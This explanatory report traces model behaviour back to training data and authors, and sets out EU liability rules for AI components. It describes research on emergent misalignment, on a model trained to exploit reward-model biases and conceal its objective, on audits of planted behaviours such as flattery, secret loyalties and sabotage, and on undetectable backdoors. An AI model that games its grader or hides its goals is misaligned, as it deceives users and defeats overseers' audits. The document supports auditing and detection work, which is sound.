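These results come from one model, and removing the directions during training also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. Removing them from a finished model's internal values while it answered eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Editing the weights after training didn't work. In one attempt, only 0.3% of the adapter's change lay along the directions, and subtracting that part made no useful difference. Nadaf also cites an experiment on another model in which steering away from such a direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%.

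The adapter causes the change, but Nadaf's evidence suggests that it draws on something already in the base model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related explanation, that general misalignment is a more stable solution for training to reach than misbehaviour limited to one task. An adapter's author who trains only on bad financial advice may therefore get much broader misbehaviour, to a degree that depends on a base model somebody else trained.

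Investigators also can't yet reliably detect from an adapter's weights that something has gone wrong. Turner and colleagues had reported a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training as a sign of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in their first round of training on bad advice but not in later rounds, although the model's behaviour changed again. They also thought at first that a few dozen examples of good advice had permanently cured the model, even against another round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

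These methods can provide evidence that a particular adapter caused a behaviour, and sometimes that one direction in it produced most of the effect, but they don't show what its author wanted. Nadaf's directions come from descriptions of a reckless speaker, but an adapter that pushes along them isn't necessarily the work of a reckless or malicious person. Its author might have been a saboteur, a firm that never checked its financial advice, or someone who collected unusual opinions about music. To tell these apart, an investigator has to go back to the training examples and the people who chose them.

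## From a behaviour back to its cause: the hidden-objective audit and training-data tracing

An investigator tracing a behaviour back to the people responsible normally starts with an odd answer, such as an omelette recipe that contains chocolate. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model to give answers like this, hid the reason, and asked four teams of researchers to find it.

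### A model that learned to please its grader

When a company trains a chatbot to give answers that people like, a second AI, called a reward model, usually scores the answers by imitating human judgement. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit. Anthropic invented 52 of these mistakes, or biases, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* mentions another, a preference for a non-standard naming style for variables in Python code.

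Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented the biases as real. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which later used the same model, reports that the documents discussed an invented academic paper attributed to a research group at Oxford. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new ones that the researchers introduced during testing. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly like them, so Anthropic concluded that the model had learned a general objective, which was to get high scores. Narrow training affected general behaviour much as it does in emergent misalignment, but here the researchers had planned it. They also trained the model never to admit why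 it behaved this way.

The auditing teams knew none of this. Each team investigated freely at first, then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. VentureBeat reports that three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions through an API (the interface that paying customers use). The three teams with weights and data found the objective and identified the 52 biases, but the fourth team failed.

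Each successful team made its breakthrough by finding the few training documents about reward-model biases. It could then read the list of biases or ask the model about it. The best team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes. That was probably unusually fast, since Samuel Marks, a lead author, told VentureBeat of teams spending a few days on such audits.

### What the weights and the data each added

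The best team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal values into a large number of features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The team gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward-model biases.

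Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence, turned up the documents just as well, so finding them did not require looking inside the model. The weights were more useful for explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. A search for text similar to the recipe returns only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model biases. By switching those features on and off, the researchers established that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The weights therefore provided evidence that the explanation found in the training data applied to this behaviour.

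The contest can't separate the two, because the team that failed had neither. The experiment was also very small. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only the API. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, and points out that real models may not have a small set of documents that explains everything wrong with them.

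### Automated auditors

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same puzzle to an AI agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools. The agent solved it only 13% of the time, and one weakness was that it tended to stick to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but pooling also requires recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. The researchers had also used this puzzle while developing the agent, which probably inflated the result.

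In February 2026, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test on 56 models, each built with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which has another AI write many varied texts for the model to continue. The agent could submit ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right, so an investigator who had to act on a single guess would do worse.

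The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the researchers had planted the behaviour by training the model on documents that describe it, but brought only modest gains when they had used conversations that demonstrate it. A developer who fine-tunes on old conversations, as the company with the billing adapter did, would produce a model that is harder to audit.

These experiments also suggest that giving investigators each adapter as a separate signed file would be a simple precaution. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with one adapter, trained a second adapter to stop the model from disclosing it, and merged the two. Before the second adapter was trained, the models often disclosed the behaviour when asked. An investigator with separate files could have switched off the second adapter and asked again.

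The hidden-objective puzzle has become easier, at least for investigators with the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model to describe a model's internal values in words and another to rebuild those values from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description presumably contains real information about the values. With this tool, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could identify the cause of the chocolate and the other behaviours without any training data. So data access was crucial in 2025 partly because the tools for reading the weights were worse.

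More data can even hurt performance. In the same experiment, agents with the full training set did worse than agents with only the early training documents, because they assumed the trouble came from the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching there.

The descriptions often contain false statements, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat them as leads to check by other methods. One lead helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker well before the prompt gave any plausible hint of this. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer accidentally left untranslated. They searched the data and found such examples.

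Audit results also depend heavily on the model and on the people involved. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt Anthropic's model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Simple questioning failed completely. One internal feature was active both on the training documents and when the model exploited a bias, but it was also active on chemistry texts, so an investigator might well have overlooked it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested models that sabotaged openly. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs within two hours, but the automated auditor alone identified only one.

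No audit is guaranteed to find every planted behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some cannot be efficiently detected by inspecting the model.

### Estimating what one example did

The mistranslated examples fit the Russian answers well, but proof would require training the model again without them. Influence functions estimate the result of such an experiment without running it. The question they answer is how a model's output would change if one training example counted for slightly more, or slightly less, in training. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

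I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(θ\*, z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output to be explained, θ\* is the trained weights, and L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(θ\*, z) lists how the error on z would respond to a small change in each weight, and ∇L(θ\*, z′) does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, is a table describing how the average training error curves around the trained weights. Its inverse converts the training example's gradient into the change the example would cause in the weights.

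Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which is its answer to how many days a refund takes. Its ten training examples average 3 days, and one of them is 12. If the error is half the squared difference, training settles on the average, so w = 3. A customer whose refund took 5 days gets the answer 3, an error of 2.

The gradient is 3 − 5 = −2 for the customer's question and 3 − 12 = −9 for the unusual example, and H is 1. The influence is (−2) × 1 × (−9) = 18. We divide this by the ten examples and estimate that removing the unusual one would raise the error on the customer's question by 1.8. If we retrain on the other nine examples, w falls to 2 and the error rises to 4.5, an increase of 2.5. The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because the formula is accurate only when one example makes a tiny difference. With ten thousand examples instead of ten, the gap would almost disappear.

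For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so nobody can calculate it, let alone invert it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three substitutes. One ignores the curvature and measures how similar the two gradients are. Another, TrackStar, estimates the curvature from the gradients. The third, K-FAC, builds an approximate H from much smaller tables for the model's layers. All three also compress the gradients to save space.

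The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but developers usually stop training large models earlier. And it considers one example at a time. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though the model might not know the fact if all 50 were removed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirms that redundant documents, as well as distracting ones, make attribution less accurate.

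### Comparing the estimates with retraining

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the usual test, called the linear datamodelling score. Researchers retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the model's output, then check how well the predictions rank the retrained models by their actual outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means the ranking is no better than chance.

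The test takes a lot of computation, so researchers mostly run it on small models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each retrained on half of the training text. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) recommends a refinement of K-FAC for its balance of accuracy and computation, based on results from a model whose layers have about 1.6 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the first study to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights, checked its estimates against a related mathematical quantity instead of retraining.

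The best results come from *MAGIC* (2025), which avoids the approximations and calculates the influence exactly by following the derivative back through the training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC's predictions match the real effect of removing data almost perfectly. For Ann and Ben in the first section, it could estimate what the model would have answered without Ann's example, or without Ben's, without retraining the model for each.

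The method is exact for only one training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the method fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data, and that its rankings may not hold for another run. This limit is acceptable for an investigation because it concerns one particular model, but the investigator needs to know the starting weights and the data order, so a signed training record would have to include both.

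The estimates are much less reliable for ordinary large models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples are at least relevant. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentence that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction. If only the first model learned the construction, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good tracing method should rank them highly. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the method, the property and the size of the model.

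They also cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which a document supporting a given fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Flaws in the method may not explain all the misses, because models can sometimes state a fact that no training document spells out, having learned it from related ones. An investigator therefore has to expect documents near the top of the list that don't mention the behaviour, and their presence doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

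Most studies of training-data influence explain the model's error on a single answer, but *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence on any behaviour that researchers can express as a suitable formula. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that measuring a concept inside the model finds the training examples behind a specific trait more directly than the usual approach, which tends to return text on the same general subject.

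### Word-for-word matches

Influence functions require too much computation to apply to trillions of tokens, so *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching text instead. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with all their training data, which for the 32-billion-weight version is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace highlights the parts of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in those documents.

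The search is fast because the researchers sort every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest matching passages, keeps the least common ones (about one for every 20 tokens of the answer), and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the conversation. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

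In one example, OLMo generates the phrase "was built for the 1962 World Fair" about the Space Needle, and OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data. The user can also see the original URL for most documents from the first stage of training.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. Many other documents say when the Space Needle was built, so the model might have written the same sentence without the matching one. In another example, a calculation that ends in 210 appears word for word in the training data, but a model that had learned the method from other problems would arrive at the same line. Establishing a cause requires finding out what the model would have written without the document.

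The absence of a match proves equally little. A model can learn a fact in one wording and repeat it in another. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with the variables renamed. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because every new name breaks up the match. In the subliminal-learning experiment, a fondness for cats was passed on through numbers, which would match nothing in an answer about cats.

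For a small component, an investigator can search the training data for likely causes of a behaviour and then test them by retraining. The company with the billing adapter could look for old conversations that resemble the wrong due date, retrain the adapter without them, and see whether the mistake disappears. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, retraining is usually too expensive, and outsiders can't search the data unless the developer publishes it.

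### From an omelette to a purpose

Anthropic's omelette example is a rare case in which outsiders can trace a behaviour back to its purpose, because the people responsible for it have explained their intent.

| Step back | What a signed record could secure | What needs inference or testimony |
|---|---|---|
| From the recipe to the documents | That these documents were in the training data | That they caused the chocolate |
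| From the documents to their writer | Which model generated them, and from what prompt | Who wrote the prompt, if several people shared an account |
| From the writer to whoever selected the documents | Which account approved the dataset for training | Who actually made the decision |
| From that person to a purpose | What they declared, and when | Whether they meant it |

Inference works well on the first step, since the researchers could switch the relevant features off and watch the recipe change. On the second step, reading the documents is misleading, because they attribute the list of biases to Oxford researchers who never wrote it. An auditor who believed this would have contacted the wrong people. A signed record of how Anthropic generated the documents would have prevented the mistake.

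The third step leads to the group at Anthropic that trained the model, which wanted to find out whether auditors could catch a model that games its grader and conceals it. An auditor who got this far without being told about the experiment would know that someone had deliberately trained the model to do this, and could reasonably guess sabotage. A saboteur could have used exactly the same documents, so only the group's own account, or evidence such as its internal messages, distinguishes the experiment from sabotage.

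Most training documents are harder to trace to an author and a purpose. A web address leads to a site, which may not name the writer, and the writer of an old page about omelettes wasn't thinking about training a model. Probably nobody at the developer chose that page either. With billions of documents, people write rules that a program uses to select them, so their intent explains the rules, not the choice of any particular page. A signed copy of the rules would at least show an investigator what the developer was trying to include or exclude.

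Testimony about a purpose is more convincing if it dates from before anyone had a reason to lie. Anthropic's group could have written down its plan before training, put a hash of the plan in a public log, and published the plan itself after the audit. Anyone could then have checked that the plan predated the discovery of the hidden objective. A saboteur could log a similar plan as a cover story, but would have to do so before every act of sabotage, and colleagues could ask why nobody had ever arranged an audit.

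## Who answers in law for a component: the EU's AI Act and product liability rules

An injured customer mainly needs to know who has to pay, even though an investigator may never find out what an author intended. In the European Union, the new Product Liability Directive determines who is liable, and the AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, determines which records a company must keep about its model. A firm that sells only an adapter can fall outside the AI Act's duties for model providers and still be fully liable under the directive.

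### What a provider has to write down

The AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies or individuals that develop such models and put them on the EU market. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate content such as text, speech or images.

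Under Article 53 of the Act, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The technical documentation has to cover the tasks the provider intends the model to perform and what the training optimises, which are roughly the declared purpose and the training objective from the first section. Of these two, the provider has to share only the intended tasks with companies that build on the model. Providers of free, open models with public weights don't have to supply documentation to regulators or to these companies, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk under the Act.

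A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a form for this documentation, with fields for the provider's legal name, the names of any parent models, the intended or prohibited uses, and evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash, where available. Companies that sign the code promise to protect the documentation from unintended alteration, but neither Article 53 nor the form requires a cryptographic signature or the name of an individual.

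The Act does require a person's signature elsewhere. The provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, must sign a declaration that the system meets the rules, and the declaration gives the signer's name and function. It covers a whole system, doesn't have to contain a hash of the weights, and isn't due yet. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which started in August 2025.

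### One third of the original computing

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the change is significant. The Commission generally presumes that it is when the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

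Suppose a base model with 4 billion weights took 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. That is the top of the range for the Commission's small example models, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The threshold is then about 2.2 × 10²³. A common estimate of training computing is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A firm that trains an adapter on 30 million tokens therefore uses about 6 × 4 billion × 30 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. (The true figure is somewhat lower because the base model's weights stay fixed.) The threshold is about 300,000 times higher, so the firm would have to train on about 9 trillion tokens to reach it.

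Few companies that modify models will become providers this way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. Cursor's Composer 2 looks like one of them. Lee Robinson estimated that Kimi K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the total computing. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as the base model, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would probably count as a provider if it offers the model in the EU, and it would be asked to name the parent model on the code's form.

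A company above the threshold generally has to document only its own modification, including the extra data and computing used. This fits the case for letting an adapter's author sign only the adapter. But computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned with 6,000 examples, which must have been a tiny fraction of its original training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the assessment as case by case, so a regulator could still argue that such a change was significant, but couldn't rely on the presumption.

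### Software and components as products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December), and the old rules still apply to earlier products. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

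Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the text approved before signature, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's phone or in the cloud. The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, give AI systems as an example but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, and "the mere source code of software". If a firm sells an adapter to be run, it seems a weak defence to argue that the adapter is information because it is a list of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. The definition of a component also covers any item, "tangible or intangible", that someone integrates into a product.

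The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for its defects, including those in components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it also counts as one. A signature by which a company claims to have made the product could be evidence that it presented itself this way, but a reviewer who signs only a test result makes no such claim.

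Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes its manufacturer. If safety law doesn't define a substantial modification, a change counts as one when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. This test doesn't depend on how much computing the change took, so a small adapter can qualify.

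The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies in the course of a commercial activity. Uploading software to a public repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial, but supplying it free of charge can be commercial. A hobbyist's adapter is therefore outside the directive. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services is a harder case, which courts will have to decide. A manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

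The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for professional purposes, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the customer who paid a late fee because of the billing adapter would need another legal basis. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back. Mondaq reports that Italy has acted alone, with a decree that gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a presumption of causation.

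### Which countries were ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments were late in passing them. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia, but Reed Smith's count seems more reliable because it cites the Lithuanian act's number and the date parliament adopted it. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

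In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland. In a country without a new law, an injured person may have to rely on the old rules, because a directive doesn't normally bind private companies directly.

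### An adapter that misses a peanut

Suppose a large company publishes an open base model, and a small firm sells an adapter that checks recipes for allergens. The firm's signed model card lists the base model's hash and a score of 198 out of 200 on test recipes. An app company merges the adapter with the base, compresses the result to 4-bit weights and sells it in a phone app. The app tells a German customer with a peanut allergy that a satay recipe contains no peanuts, and she ends up in hospital.

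The app company is the manufacturer of the finished product, so she can claim compensation from it no matter which component was at fault. Whether the small firm is also liable depends on where the defect arose. An expert could run the firm's 200 recipes through the model before and after compression. If the uncompressed version scores 198 and the compressed one 171, the compression is the likely cause. If the score barely changes and both versions miss the satay, the adapter may be the cause, although the base could be too.

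| Party | What it wants to prove | Signed record that helps | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The app company supplied this copy | The app company's signature on its files | Whether the copy was defective |
| App company | It used the firm's adapter unaltered and compressed it as described | Hashes of the base and adapter, with a recipe that others can rerun | Whether compression made the model unsafe |
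| Small firm | The adapter worked before compression | A test result tied to hashes of the adapter, base and questions | Whether the test resembled customers' recipes |
| Base developer | Its weights were different from the ones in the app, or unchanged | The signature on the original release | Whether a free release was commercial |

Even a clear drop from 198 to 171 might not free the small firm from liability. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and if the firm advertised the adapter for phones, it should probably have expected customers to compress it. If the app company pays compensation, it can try to recover money from the firm, unless it waived that right by contract. The directive allows such waivers in order to protect small software makers, but they don't limit what the customer can claim.

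If a volunteer had compressed the model and shared it for free, the volunteer would be exempt from liability, even if a complete chain of valid signatures identified them. The customer could then claim from the small firm, but if the firm showed that the defect arose later, she might have nobody to claim from.

The customer faces another obstacle because the app harmed her by giving wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper did not become a defective product by printing a health tip that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. The app company could argue that its answer was no different. She could reply that the defect lay in the software that produced the answer, and that the new directive expressly covers software. Her argument looks stronger, but the point is unsettled.

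### Getting hold of the evidence

The customer doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the model. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the app company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. According to A&O Shearman, the German law goes further than the directive by letting courts order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers. The small firm could therefore have to produce its training data even if the customer hasn't sued it. However, a third party may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court doesn't presume a defect if it does.

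If the firm's signed model card includes a hash of that data, the firm can't quietly remove mislabelled satay recipes first.

If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove the causal link. Influence functions and interpretability tools may therefore matter less to the customer than to the companies, which have to rebut the presumption or argue about who reimburses whom.

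### Testing the claim of immunity

These rules contradict the Coalition for Secure AI's claim, quoted in the first section, that signing makes producers immune. The directive doesn't list a signature as a defence, and a manufacturer can't exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. An injured person can also win without proving negligence.

Signing helps with two of the defences. A manufacturer can use a signature to show that it never put a tampered file on the market, or that a defect probably arose after release. The second defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update. If an attacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective, the attacker's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the customer.

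The directive still allows negligence claims under national law. In such a claim, the small firm's signed test might show that it took care, but if both failed recipes contained peanuts, the same record would show that the firm knew of the problem. Foley, a US law firm, says a vendor's own attestations may not be enough in high-stakes litigation without independent verification.

A signed list of warnings doesn't protect the firm either. Courts take the stated purpose into account when deciding what safety people can expect, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning such as "not for people with severe allergies" would do little to protect a firm whose product is meant to find allergens.

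### The responsibility gap

A company can owe compensation under the directive even if nobody did anything wrong. The European Union justifies this as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology, without deciding whether anybody deserves blame.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. On the traditional view, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. The maker of a learning machine can't, in principle, predict everything it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. He applied the argument to legal liability as well as to blame. By contrast,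 the recitals of the EU's product liability directive state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

An author may foresee the kind of problem without foreseeing the particular case. The first people to fine-tune a model on insecure code had little reason to expect it to praise Nazis, but anyone who does so now can read about that result beforehand. Even an author who can't guess what will go wrong can choose whether to test a model before releasing it, and we can blame an author who carelessly skips testing. This narrows Matthias's gap, but it doesn't help with an author who ran every reasonable test and still missed something.

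Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, so a small firm can't defend itself by saying it hadn't read the research. EU countries may restrict this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith.

Daniel Tigard denied that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argued that we hold people responsible in several ways, including asking for an explanation and demanding better conduct, and that we can still do these things when blaming someone for the outcome would be inappropriate. This seems right about the practices, but someone who thinks responsibility means deserving blame will reply that Tigard is describing something other than responsibility.

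The most useful proposal for signatures is that people can take responsibility in advance. In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a commander could accept blame and punishment beforehand for whatever the weapons did. Maximilian Kiener (2022) rejected this but argued that people can make themselves answerable, that is, owe others an explanation. Signing the words "we vouch for this adapter" could make the signer answerable in this sense. The signer would have to explain how the firm tested the adapter and what it will change, but would not be guilty of an error that nobody could have foreseen.

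Such a commitment is fair only if the signer makes it freely and has some power over the component. An engineer who logs in on release day because the company needs an account for the signature may have had no real choice and no such power. The certificate still carries that engineer's email address, which makes it easy to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

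### Should the record name individuals?

The main argument for naming individuals is that companies can close, change owners or blame a departed employee, while a named person can still explain why they chose certain data. People may also take more care over work that carries their name. Structural engineers already sign building plans, but they usually have the authority to refuse, and it would be unfair to require a model's engineer to sign personally without giving them the same right.

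Naming individual contributors exposes them to risks that a company doesn't face. Strangers may harass someone whose name appears on an unpopular model, and an attacker who wants to steal a release key learns whom to target. A transparency log makes this worse because nobody can quietly remove an entry after the person changes jobs or receives threats. EU privacy law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent public record. Volunteers might stop contributing, and naming them would do little for injured customers because the directive exempts non-commercial open-source work.

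For a company's components, it seems best for the company to sign publicly and keep a private record of who approved what. The company could log a hash of the record combined with a secret random number, so that nobody can test guesses at the names. A court could later order the company to produce the record and check it against the hash for alterations. The log wouldn't show whether the company had entered the right names.

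An individual who sells an adapter commercially is a manufacturer, and an injured customer has to be able to find that person, though the name doesn't have to be public. Under the directive, a customer who can't identify a liable party in the EU can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month becomes liable, so it has a good reason to check who its sellers are.

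A long-lived pseudonym with its own key lets others judge a volunteer by their past work, but it gives little protection against a patient saboteur. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. It came from a contributor called Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years earning the project's trust. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. A rule requiring real names would probably have produced another false name unless the project had also checked identity documents, which many honest volunteers would refuse to hand over.
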